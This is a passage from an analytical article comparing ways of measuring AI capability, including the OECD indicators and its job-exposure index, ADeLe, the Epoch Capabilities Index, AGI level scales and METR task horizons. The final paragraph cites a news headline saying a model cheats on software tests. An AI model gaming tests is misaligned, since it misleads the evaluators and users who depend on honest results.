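The scales address robustness better, at least for physical abilities. The level 3 descriptor for vision covers some variation in lighting and in the appearance of objects. Level 2 for manipulation allows for objects placed at random within a defined region, and sets no time limit. An evaluator can use these details to decide what to vary in a test. The short descriptor for language is less helpful because it doesn't mention changes in the wording of a request.

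### Can experts judge what AI can do?

The ratings depend on the experts' judgement, so it would help to know how accurate such judgements have been. In a 2017 pilot, the OECD asked experts how well AI could do on the literacy test from the Survey of Adult Skills, then compared their estimates with adults' results. It concluded that AI already outperformed most people on basic information-processing tasks.

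The pilot is weak evidence that experts can judge AI accurately, because its figures for AI came from the experts themselves, while its figures for people came from a test. Checking the experts' judgments would have required running the AI systems of the time on the same questions and comparing the results one by one.

A few years later, language models could take tests of this kind themselves. A July 2023 paper, listed on the project page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, compared GPT, the models behind ChatGPT, with 15-year-olds on PISA. By 2025, according to the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, AI could outperform students on many educational tests, including PISA. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

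Tests like PISA also measure something different from the indicators. In the same article, the OECD's team wrote that ChatGPT could beat most students on such tests and that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales". Both can be true because PISA tests what 15-year-olds have learned at school, while the top of each scale covers the whole of a human ability, including many things that no written exam covers. A high PISA score therefore can't show whether AI has reached a given level.

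Even a panel that predicted exam results perfectly might be poor at assigning levels. It is much harder to prove an expert wrong about whether AI shows "advanced logical and social reasoning" than about whether it can answer an exam question, which has a marking scheme. The best available check would be whether panels working separately agree. The peer review was not designed for this, because the reviewers commented on the framework and the scales.

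The OECD plans a monthly survey of experts, modeled on a University of Chicago panel of economists. If it published the full range of answers, readers could see whether a rating of 3 reflected broad agreement or a split between 2 and 4. The overview table gives only one whole number for each ability, so readers had to consult the written commentary to see how close language models were to level 2.

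### Limitations and updates

The OECD is open about the weaknesses of the beta version. Besides the uneven supply of tests, it lists four areas for further work:

- **Coverage.** The nine scales leave out some capabilities. A technical volume from the OECD contains a draft scale for consciousness, which was not part of the beta version.
- **Structure.** The scales use benchmarks inconsistently, some of the abilities overlap, and the scales do not yet account for groups of AI systems that work together.
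- **Human baselines.** The OECD wants the choice between average people and experts to be consistent across the scales, or at least deliberate.
- **Updates.** The OECD needs a regular process for reviewing the ratings and an up-to-date collection of test results.

The OECD has begun collecting tests of AI in an online repository, which sorts them by ability and level and lets researchers submit their own. It also intends to find levels that lack good tests and begin developing assessments for them in 2027. These assessments would be the most valuable improvement, because they would replace expert estimates with test results at the top of the scales, where the experts have the least evidence.

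The OECD also accepts that many researchers may disagree with its judgements about 2024, but the age of the ratings is now a bigger problem. They were made too early to cover the reasoning models OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek R1, which the OECD left for the next edition. The experts found that reasoning was one of the main weaknesses of language models, so the ratings for language and problem solving are probably the most out of date.

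The OECD planned the first update for the beginning of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments in February 2026, still describes the indicators as a beta version and makes updating them a priority for the year. The OECD's project page lists publications up to 26 May 2026, but no new ratings. Meanwhile, the OECD has been applying the indicators to jobs. *AI's Implications for work* (2026) announced a conference session on 1 April to introduce a database of occupations, and the OECD published its exposure measure on 26 May.

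### Subtracting AI levels from job requirements

The exposure measure estimates how close AI is to being able to do the work of each occupation. Its main output is the AI Capability Gap index, which compares the levels an occupation requires on the nine scales with the levels AI has reached. A small gap means high exposure. The OECD presents the index as a guide to how AI may affect work over the next 5 to 10 years, and says the actual effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and social choices.

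An example from 2025 shows how a gap arises. The OECD looked at one part of a teacher's job, adapting methods and materials to the needs of different students, and made a tentative estimate of the levels it requires. Subtracting the November 2024 ratings gives these gaps:

| Ability | Level the task requires | AI's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
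| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The simplest index would add up the gaps, counting zero wherever AI meets or exceeds the requirement. The total for this task on these three scales is 7. An occupation that required level 5 on all nine scales would have a total gap of 23.

Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports the published index for several groups of occupations:

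| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers are at or near zero.

These figures depend heavily on which AI ratings the index uses. The OECD refers to "current AI systems", but the only ratings it appears to have published before the index came out were those of November 2024. If the index uses them, they were already 18 months old at its release. Wealth Professional reports that a rise of just one level in AI's cognitive capabilities would spread high exposure to computing, mathematics, business, finance and parts of management. An update that raised the cognitive ratings by one level would therefore change the measure's main message.

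Subtracting levels also assumes that all steps on the scales are the same size. The OECD claims only that the levels are in order of difficulty, and order alone doesn't justify subtraction. Suppose that job X requires level 5 in language, where AI is at level 3, and nothing else that AI lacks. Its gap is 2. Job Y requires level 3 in social interaction, problem solving and metacognition, and AI is at level 2 in each. Its total gap is 3, so job X seems closer to what AI can do. But if the step from level 4 to level 5 in language is three times as large as the other steps, X has a gap of 4 and Y is closer.

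The index also assumes that a step on one scale is worth as much as a step on another. The treatment of hallucination casts doubt on this, because the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 on one scale and similar abilities appear at level 5 on others. A job that depends on checking facts could have a small or large gap depending on which scale covers that requirement.

Rounding also affects the results. Language models only just reached level 3 for language. If the experts had chosen level 2, a simple sum would have gone up by one point for every occupation that requires level 3 or higher, which is more than the gap of 0.8 for office and administrative work.

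A gap of zero avoids some of these problems. To say that AI meets every requirement of a job, we only need to know the order of the levels, not the size of the steps between them. But a zero gap still depends on AI's level meaning the same thing as the job's level. Suppose that bookkeeping requires level 3 in language and AI is rated at level 3, so the gap is zero. AI received that rating for meeting "most aspects" of the level, and it tends to state false information. An employer who needs accurate accounts may be relying on the aspect that AI lacks. The gap may also be zero only because different systems meet different requirements, in which case no single product could do the job.

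The requirements for each job are also uncertain. In 2025, the OECD planned to ask people who know a sample of occupations what levels those occupations require, then use AI and statistical methods to extend the answers to about 900 occupations in O*NET, a US database of jobs. An error in a requirement changes the gap as much as an equal error in an AI rating.

The broad ranking probably holds despite all this. Only very uneven steps would reverse the order of office work (0.8) and social services (6.4), and the result agrees with the common view that routine information processing is easier for AI than work that depends on personal judgement. The difference between food preparation (2.5) and sales (2.6) is much too small to mean anything.

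## Statistical scales built from benchmark results

The OECD's experts read the benchmark results and judged which level they matched. Other researchers calculate a system's position on a scale from the results themselves, so that less depends on anyone's overall impression. One method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), starts by rating the demands of each test item and gives each system 18 numbers. The other, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead estimates difficulty from the scores of many systems on many benchmarks and gives each system a single number.

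### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues released ADeLe as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Eleven of its 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences and everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which make it harder without requiring more of any ability.

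Length needs its own scale because benchmark designers often make items harder by lengthening them. Suppose an item consists of ten simple additions and gives credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets each addition right 97% of the time will pass only about 74% of these items. An evaluator who ignored length would underrate the system's arithmetic.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the demand and each level from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example items per level. Every item gets a rating on every scale. For example, in one psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves the marble to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

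The researchers collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. That was too many to rate by hand on 18 scales, so they told OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate them, reasoning step by step before each rating. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of 50 items for each scale, with three people per item. They discussed any item on which they differed by two levels or more, and took a majority vote on the rest. On an index of agreement where 0.7 usually counts as good, agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86.

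The five people all co-wrote the paper, so the check shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them consistently, and that GPT-4o's ratings mostly match theirs. Outsiders might agree less, especially on the scale for social science knowledge, where these five reached only 0.70.

### What the levels have to do with people

The researchers wanted a step on one scale to be comparable with a step on another, so they tied the levels to the share of people who could answer a question. They started with the knowledge scales, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They used statistics on how many people reach each stage to estimate that about one person in 100 could answer a typical level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a typical level 5 question.

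They then made this into a rule of thumb for all the scales. An item belongs at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly, but a group of 100 would not. The group must be 10,000 people at level 4 and 100,000 at level 5. Level 3 therefore covers items that between 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 100 people can answer.

The OECD's levels are only in order of difficulty, whereas each step in ADeLe is supposed to make success about ten times rarer, whichever ability it concerns. Zhou and colleagues also treat their scales like length or weight, with a true zero, so that a level 6 item would demand twice as much as a level 3 item. That is a strong claim to make about ratings that are whole numbers from 0 to 5. The tenfold rule comes from education statistics, and it is far from obvious that skill in understanding other minds becomes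 rarer at higher levels the way chemistry knowledge does. The natural way to find out would be to give the items to large samples of people. Even steps that are equal for people may not be equal for AI.

### From ratings to an ability

Once the items have ratings, measuring a system's ability on one scale takes four steps:

1. Run the system on the items and keep only those on which the chosen demand dominates. An item rated 3 for natural science knowledge stays in only if none of its other ratings is above 3.
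2. Work out the system's success rate at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these rates.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's ability.

The first step is there because a system might fail a chemistry question for a reason other than a lack of chemistry knowledge, such as the long chain of logic the question requires. Ideally, each item would make only one demand, but such items are very rare.

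The paper's example is Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. For natural science knowledge, 3,785 of the 16,108 items pass the first step, most of them at level 4, and the model's ability is estimated at 4.3. This means it has an even chance of solving items at level 4.3, a better chance at level 3, a much better one at level 2 and a worse one at level 5, so it can still fail items below level 4.3.

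The model answers 62% of these items correctly. If someone added 500 more copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, almost the whole test would consist of level 5 items, and the average would fall below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change and the curve gives equal weight to all levels with at least 100 items. Levels with fewer items count for less. When Zhou and colleagues removed most of the ADeLe items that closely resembled others, the much smaller set of 6,179 gave nearly the same abilities.

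An ability of 4.3 still means only a 50% chance of success on tasks at level 4.3. Anyone who needs a higher success rate must also know how steeply success falls as tasks get harder, which a list of abilities doesn't show. The table shows how much this slope matters for two invented systems with the same ability. The log odds of success fall by one logit per level for the first system and by two for the second.

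| Required success rate | Highest difficulty, one logit per level | Highest difficulty, two logits per level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 99% | none | 2.0 |

The first system fails a 99% requirement at every level because its curve starts at 98.7%. Real curves can also start below 100%, and those of early language models start well below it. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a question with no demands requires a system to understand that it should give an answer, and some early models just repeated the question. They suggest thinking of the starting point as a system's "base reliability".

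If a system's base reliability is 90%, it cannot meet a 95% requirement on even the easiest tasks. However, the battery contains no items rated 0 on every scale, so base reliability is an extrapolation from harder items. To find out how often a system fails at trivial tasks, an employer would do better to test it on them directly.

A similar problem occurs at the top of the scales. Some systems succeed on more than half of the level 5 items, so their abilities lie beyond the hardest items in the test. To make the curve come down, the researchers add an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and weight it heavily. An ability of 7 therefore reflects this assumption as well as the test results. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the profiles to 21 models and notes that some of their scores are extrapolations of this kind.

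The original 15 models include nothing more advanced than OpenAI's o1, so today's best systems would probably exceed the top of several scales. In an article urging others to use the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since March 2025 and asks other researchers to help write new versions.

### How well the ratings predict success

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which items a system will get right. As a simple example, suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. We would expect the system to fail because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2.

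For their main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of the 15 models. The predictor uses an item's 18 ratings, plus a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the model's chance of success. The best result, 0.88, was for GPT-4o.

The 88% figure is an AUROC, not the share of predictions that were correct. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o answered 71% of the items correctly, so a predictor that gave every item the same high chance of success would be right 71% of the time, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

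GPT-4o had also rated the items, which might have made its performance easier to predict. This probably wasn't the main reason, because Llama-3.1-405B was nearly as predictable, at 0.87.

The researchers also tried predictors with fewer ratings. These are the averages for all 15 models, with more weight on the models that did better:

| What the predictor sees | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
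|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to use AI for a new kind of work. The full predictor does much better than guessing there, but clearly worse than on familiar tasks. The drop was larger for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11), which people now use for difficult work, than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of varied and very hard items in the training data. The predicted probabilities worsened less than the sorting, differing from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

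The bottom row shows that, on familiar tasks, how unusual, long and guessable an item is accounts for about 70% of the full predictor's advantage over guessing. The benchmarks were supposed to measure abilities, and none of these features is one.

ADeLe provides little information about robustness, because two wordings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, even if a system answers one correctly and fails the other.

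The ADeLe Team considers its approach more robust than the OECD's, but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and can complement its own, especially for policy makers. ADeLe still relies on expert judgement for the rubrics, but anyone can check the ratings by applying the same rubrics to the same items. An expert's overall impression of a system is much harder to check.

### Pooling the scores of many systems

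The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, released in December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the statistical model behind it. The model has a single equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The score is the share of benchmark b that AI model m gets right. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how much its items vary in difficulty. σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) comes from the Rasch model, so a score of 50% again means capability equals difficulty. The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination, but the equation treats a whole benchmark as one item.

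The equation can compare systems that have never taken the same test, as an invented example shows. System P has taken only benchmark X and scored 50%. System Q has taken only benchmark Y and scored 27%. System R has taken both, scoring 88% on X and 50% on Y. Both slopes are 1.

1. P scored 50% on X, so P's capability equals X's difficulty.
2. R's capability is 2 units above X's difficulty, because σ(2) is 88%, and equal to Y's difficulty. Y is therefore 2 units harder than X.
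3. Q's capability is 1 unit below Y's difficulty, because σ(−1) is 27%. That puts Q 1 unit above X, and so 1 unit above P.

Q is the more capable system, even though its score is much lower. In human testing, this method is called calibration, except that here shared test-takers take the place of shared items. Like any calibration, it works only if both benchmarks measure the same ability.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. Fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have been only loosely connected to the rest.

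The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark that is now very easy, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The published index uses the same method with newer data and larger numbers. In Epoch AI's tables, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The highest score Epoch AI reported in September 2026 was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

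### What a score of 167 leaves out

The index has no level descriptors, so scores don't show what a system at 167 can do that a system at 150 can't. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models to interpret differences in score. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5 is about 0.7 times that gap. This gives someone who used both older models a rough sense of how large the improvement is, but not of which tasks have become possible. The researchers admit that people's intuitions about models are vague and may be wrong.

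They also found that capability on their scale correlates closely with the length of task that AI can complete, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Task length gives the scale a more natural unit, but it comes from a separate set of tests, and estimating it from the fitted line is less direct than measuring it for the system itself.

The index has no required success rate either. Because its equation uses only total scores, we can't tell from the index whether a system would solve the same problems again. ADeLe's 50% refers to items of roughly equal difficulty, while a 50% benchmark score may come from a mix of trivial and extremely hard items.

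Epoch AI got some of the scores by running the tests itself in a consistent way and took the rest from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same harness for every model. A model's estimated capability may therefore combine results from several systems built around that model.

### Tests that nearly every system fails

The equation gives imprecise difficulty estimates for new, very hard benchmarks. If the slope is 1, a system 4 units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 1.8%, and a system 6 units below should score 0.2%. On a test of 50 problems, either system would usually solve one problem or none, so these results barely distinguish a gap of 4 units from a gap of 6. Scores near 50% would make the gap clear, but no system scores that high on these benchmarks yet.

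Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in capabilities to one of these estimates would therefore tend to predict success too late.

ADeLe avoids this problem because a rater can put an item at level 5 before any system has solved it. But the rater may be wrong, and the mistake could go unnoticed until systems begin to succeed.

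### Scales that move

The ADeLe team's main criticism of the Epoch index is that it is "populational", meaning that each system's rating depends on which other systems and benchmarks are in the data. Suppose ten new models take benchmark X and do worse than expected. X's estimated difficulty may then rise, which raises the rating of every older model that scored well on X, even though nobody has retested those models. ADeLe calculates a system's abilities from that system's results alone, so adding new models can't change them.

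The complaint is correct in principle, but scores may change little in practice. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart. Ho and colleagues also varied the number of benchmarks required to include a model and got very similar results.

The choice of benchmarks seems to matter more. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a similar equation to build a one-number scale for estimating how fast AI is getting cheaper at a given level of capability. The scale used 4,605 scores from 782 models. Ten benchmarks that had been run on both older and newer models served as anchors, placing the two generations on the same scale.

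Zhu could check nine of the anchor benchmarks for signs that they worked differently for older and newer models, and six showed such signs. The pattern was consistent with contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. If newer models have seen the questions, their scores on these benchmarks will be too high, and the scale will overstate their lead over older models.

Leaving out the six suspect anchors barely changed the order of the models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them much more. Under two of Zhu's three methods for handling measurement error, the part of the price fall that came from rising capability shrank to about half. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

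This suggests we can trust the index more to rank two systems than to measure the distance between them. The 0.7 figure for GPT-6 Astra depends on such distances, as does any claim that progress has sped up. The LessWrong post lists ADeLe's independence from other models as an advantage for tracking progress, and Zhu's result makes that advantage more important.

ADeLe's scales can shift too, because they depend on the rater. Zhou and colleagues expect better language models to give better ratings, and a better rater would move some items to other levels and change the ability scores of systems that had stayed the same. They also acknowledge that their method of selecting items makes the results depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery. Still, researchers can hold these choices constant by keeping the same rubrics, items and version of GPT-4o, whereas they can't stop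 companies from releasing new models.

### One dimension or several?

The Epoch index assumes a single number can represent a system's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, and say they chose it to see whether the simplest version would give useful results.

Researchers have looked for patterns in the scores of many models to find out how many numbers are needed. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on all the others, a single underlying ability (a factor) can explain most of the differences between them. If mathematics scores rise and fall separately from reading scores, at least two factors are needed. Studies disagree on the number; of the two analyses mentioned earlier, one found three factors and the other found one. The ADeLe Team also cites a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI itself that found two.

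The ADeLe Team convincingly explains the disagreement by pointing out that these methods can only detect abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If every model can spell, or if none can plan a long project, spelling and planning will not show up as factors, however important they are. The abilities that distinguish models change with each generation, so studies from different years can reach different answers without making a mistake. The results also depend on which benchmarks are used. Epoch AI's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests, which could hardly have revealed a separate social ability.

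The Team also argues, less convincingly, that it is inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning that they do well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. Factor studies of this kind usually use average scores on whole benchmarks, and one factor could explain most of the differences between those averages even if every model failed on scattered easy items.

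The Epoch model's errors show that a single number doesn't fully capture an AI model's capabilities. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation explained 71% of the variation on average, and some of its errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies trained their models for different strengths.

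ADeLe gives clearer evidence that capability has several dimensions. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved their logical and quantitative reasoning, even in fairly small models. A small reasoning model can therefore be good at logic but have poor factual knowledge. A single score would understate its logic and overstate its knowledge.

We may not need all 18 ratings. On new benchmarks, the predictor with six ratings did almost as well as the one with 19 numbers, and further tests showed gains levelling off after about eight ratings. But the most useful ratings varied between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most important for Meta's Llama models but was not in the top ten for a family of small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A short list that works for today's models might therefore leave out what distinguishes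 later ones.

Adding more benchmarks like the current ones to the pool may not settle the question. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with the abilities it found from the items' ratings. For nine of the benchmarks, the two did not overlap. The criterion was strict, because a benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if its items covered a good range of difficulty. TimeQA, for example, does test reasoning about time, but only over a narrow range of difficulty. Other benchmarks mixed several abilities. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a system's total could rise because it improved on any of them.

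A single number is probably good enough for following the best systems from year to year, provided that readers pay more attention to the order of the scores than to the distances between them. It is a poor guide to whether a system can do a particular task, such as checking a contract or planning an experiment, because that depends on the system's weakest relevant ability, which high scores on other abilities can hide.

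## Comparison with people: percentiles and task length

Evaluators often describe AI by comparing it with people, because most people have a rough idea of what a good accountant can do or what a programmer can finish in an afternoon. A score of 167 on the Epoch index means little to someone who has never used models with similar scores. Some evaluators report the share of people that a system outperforms, and others report how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system can complete.

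### Levels defined by percentiles

The best-known percentile scale comes from *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they do that well. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the thresholds for the middle levels:

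| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Every level has a narrow and a general version. Grammarly, a program that checks spelling and grammar, is an example of expert narrow AI. To be a "Competent AGI", a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. The DeepMind paper put the leading language models of its time at "Emerging AGI" and said no public system had reached "Competent AGI". The paper also has a scale for autonomy, running from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, as *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explains.

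The DeepMind paper requires a system to reach a level on only "most" cognitive tasks. If there were 100 tasks, a system could be a Competent AGI by matching the median skilled adult on 51 of them, however badly it did on the other 49. The OECD's "most aspects" rule has the same weakness. The DeepMind paper also doesn't list the tasks, so nobody can calculate a system's general level from it.

Later papers have used the scale in different ways. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* proposes levels for engineering, where evaluators can check designs objectively. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is about AI that far surpasses people, defines human-level AI as "Competent AGI".

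### A well-educated adult as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult instead of using a percentile. An AI system counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that adult's. The paper's list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of research on ability tests.

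The list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". Most of them have several parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. The paper gives these scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
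| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Capping each ability is a good feature because a model that knows far more than any person still gets no more than 10% for knowledge, so its extra knowledge can't make up for an inability to form new memories. On most benchmarks, extra knowledge would keep raising the average.

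A total of 100% has a clear meaning, but a system with 90% might be slightly weak at everything or unable to store any memories. The total also depends on how the list divides the mind into abilities. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability out of nine, GPT-5 would score 61%.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, not as a fixed dataset. This makes the test harder to train for and the definition easier to update, but two assessors may choose different questions and get different scores. They also leave out physical abilities and warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

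### Which people?

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which people, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The choice of people alone can change a rating by several levels.

Even papers that use the same scale differ on which people they compare a system with. DeepMind's threshold for "competent" is the median of skilled adults, but *From AGI to ASI* describes it as the median human level. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) refers only to the share of people a system outperforms.

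Suppose that 5% of adults can program, and that all of them program better than anyone in the other 95%. A system that outperforms 96% of all adults is an expert compared with the general population. But it outperforms only one in five programmers, so it is not even competent compared with skilled adults. To reach the median programmer, it would have to outperform 97.5% of adults.

Percentiles also don't show the success rate. If the median specialist solves 40% of a set of hard problems, a system that solves 40% counts as competent, even though it fails most of them. Epoch AI reports that people get about 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, so a system that matched them would fail more than a quarter of the time. On work such as copying account numbers, where people rarely make mistakes, a system with 99% accuracy might be worse than almost every clerk. Comparison with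 people can help an employer who wants to know whether AI would be more reliable than the present staff, but it doesn't help someone who needs a fixed standard of safety.

Placing an AI at the top levels requires a large comparison group. A random sample of four skilled people has about a 4% chance of including anyone from the top 1%, and it takes 69 people to raise that chance to 50%. Evaluators rarely test that many specialists on one task, so claims that AI is at the "virtuoso" level often rest on competitions or on judgement. The sources disagree even about Go, which has professional rankings. The reproduced table lists the program AlphaGo as virtuoso, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* calls it superhuman.

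### From working times to a task horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, asks how long a task takes a person. Its measure is the task horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR now calculates it:

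1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
2. The AI system, a model in a harness, attempts each task six times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom.
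4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation of the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. α is higher for more capable systems, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. This is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.5, its chance of success is 62% on one-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks.

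The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, but it is often misread as how long an AI system can work on its own. METR says that systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need only a fraction of that time.

### How good are the human times?

METR's testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task with little context, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the project would usually be faster.

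Data on human completion times are limited. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and that it had no valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest systems. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

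METR also leaves out failed attempts. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four, and two others give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.8 hours, but half the group would have needed more than eight hours or could not have done the task at all. A method that accounted for failures would give a longer time, and so a longer horizon for AI. METR says it excludes failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

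Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the testers were such a small and biased sample that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the results. That goes too far for the long-run trend, because if every human time were 30% too long, every horizon would also be 30% too long and the growth rate would stay the same. The objection is stronger against a claim that a particular system has an eight-hour horizon, which depends directly on the human times. One of METR's researchers has also pointed out that errors affecting only the long tasks would distort the recent trend.

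Even accurate times don't always reflect how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

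### Recent figures and the end of the ruler

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, can complete tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR first reported 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March.

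In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite can't reliably measure longer horizons. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails in order to locate the point where success falls to 50%, and it was running out of such tasks.

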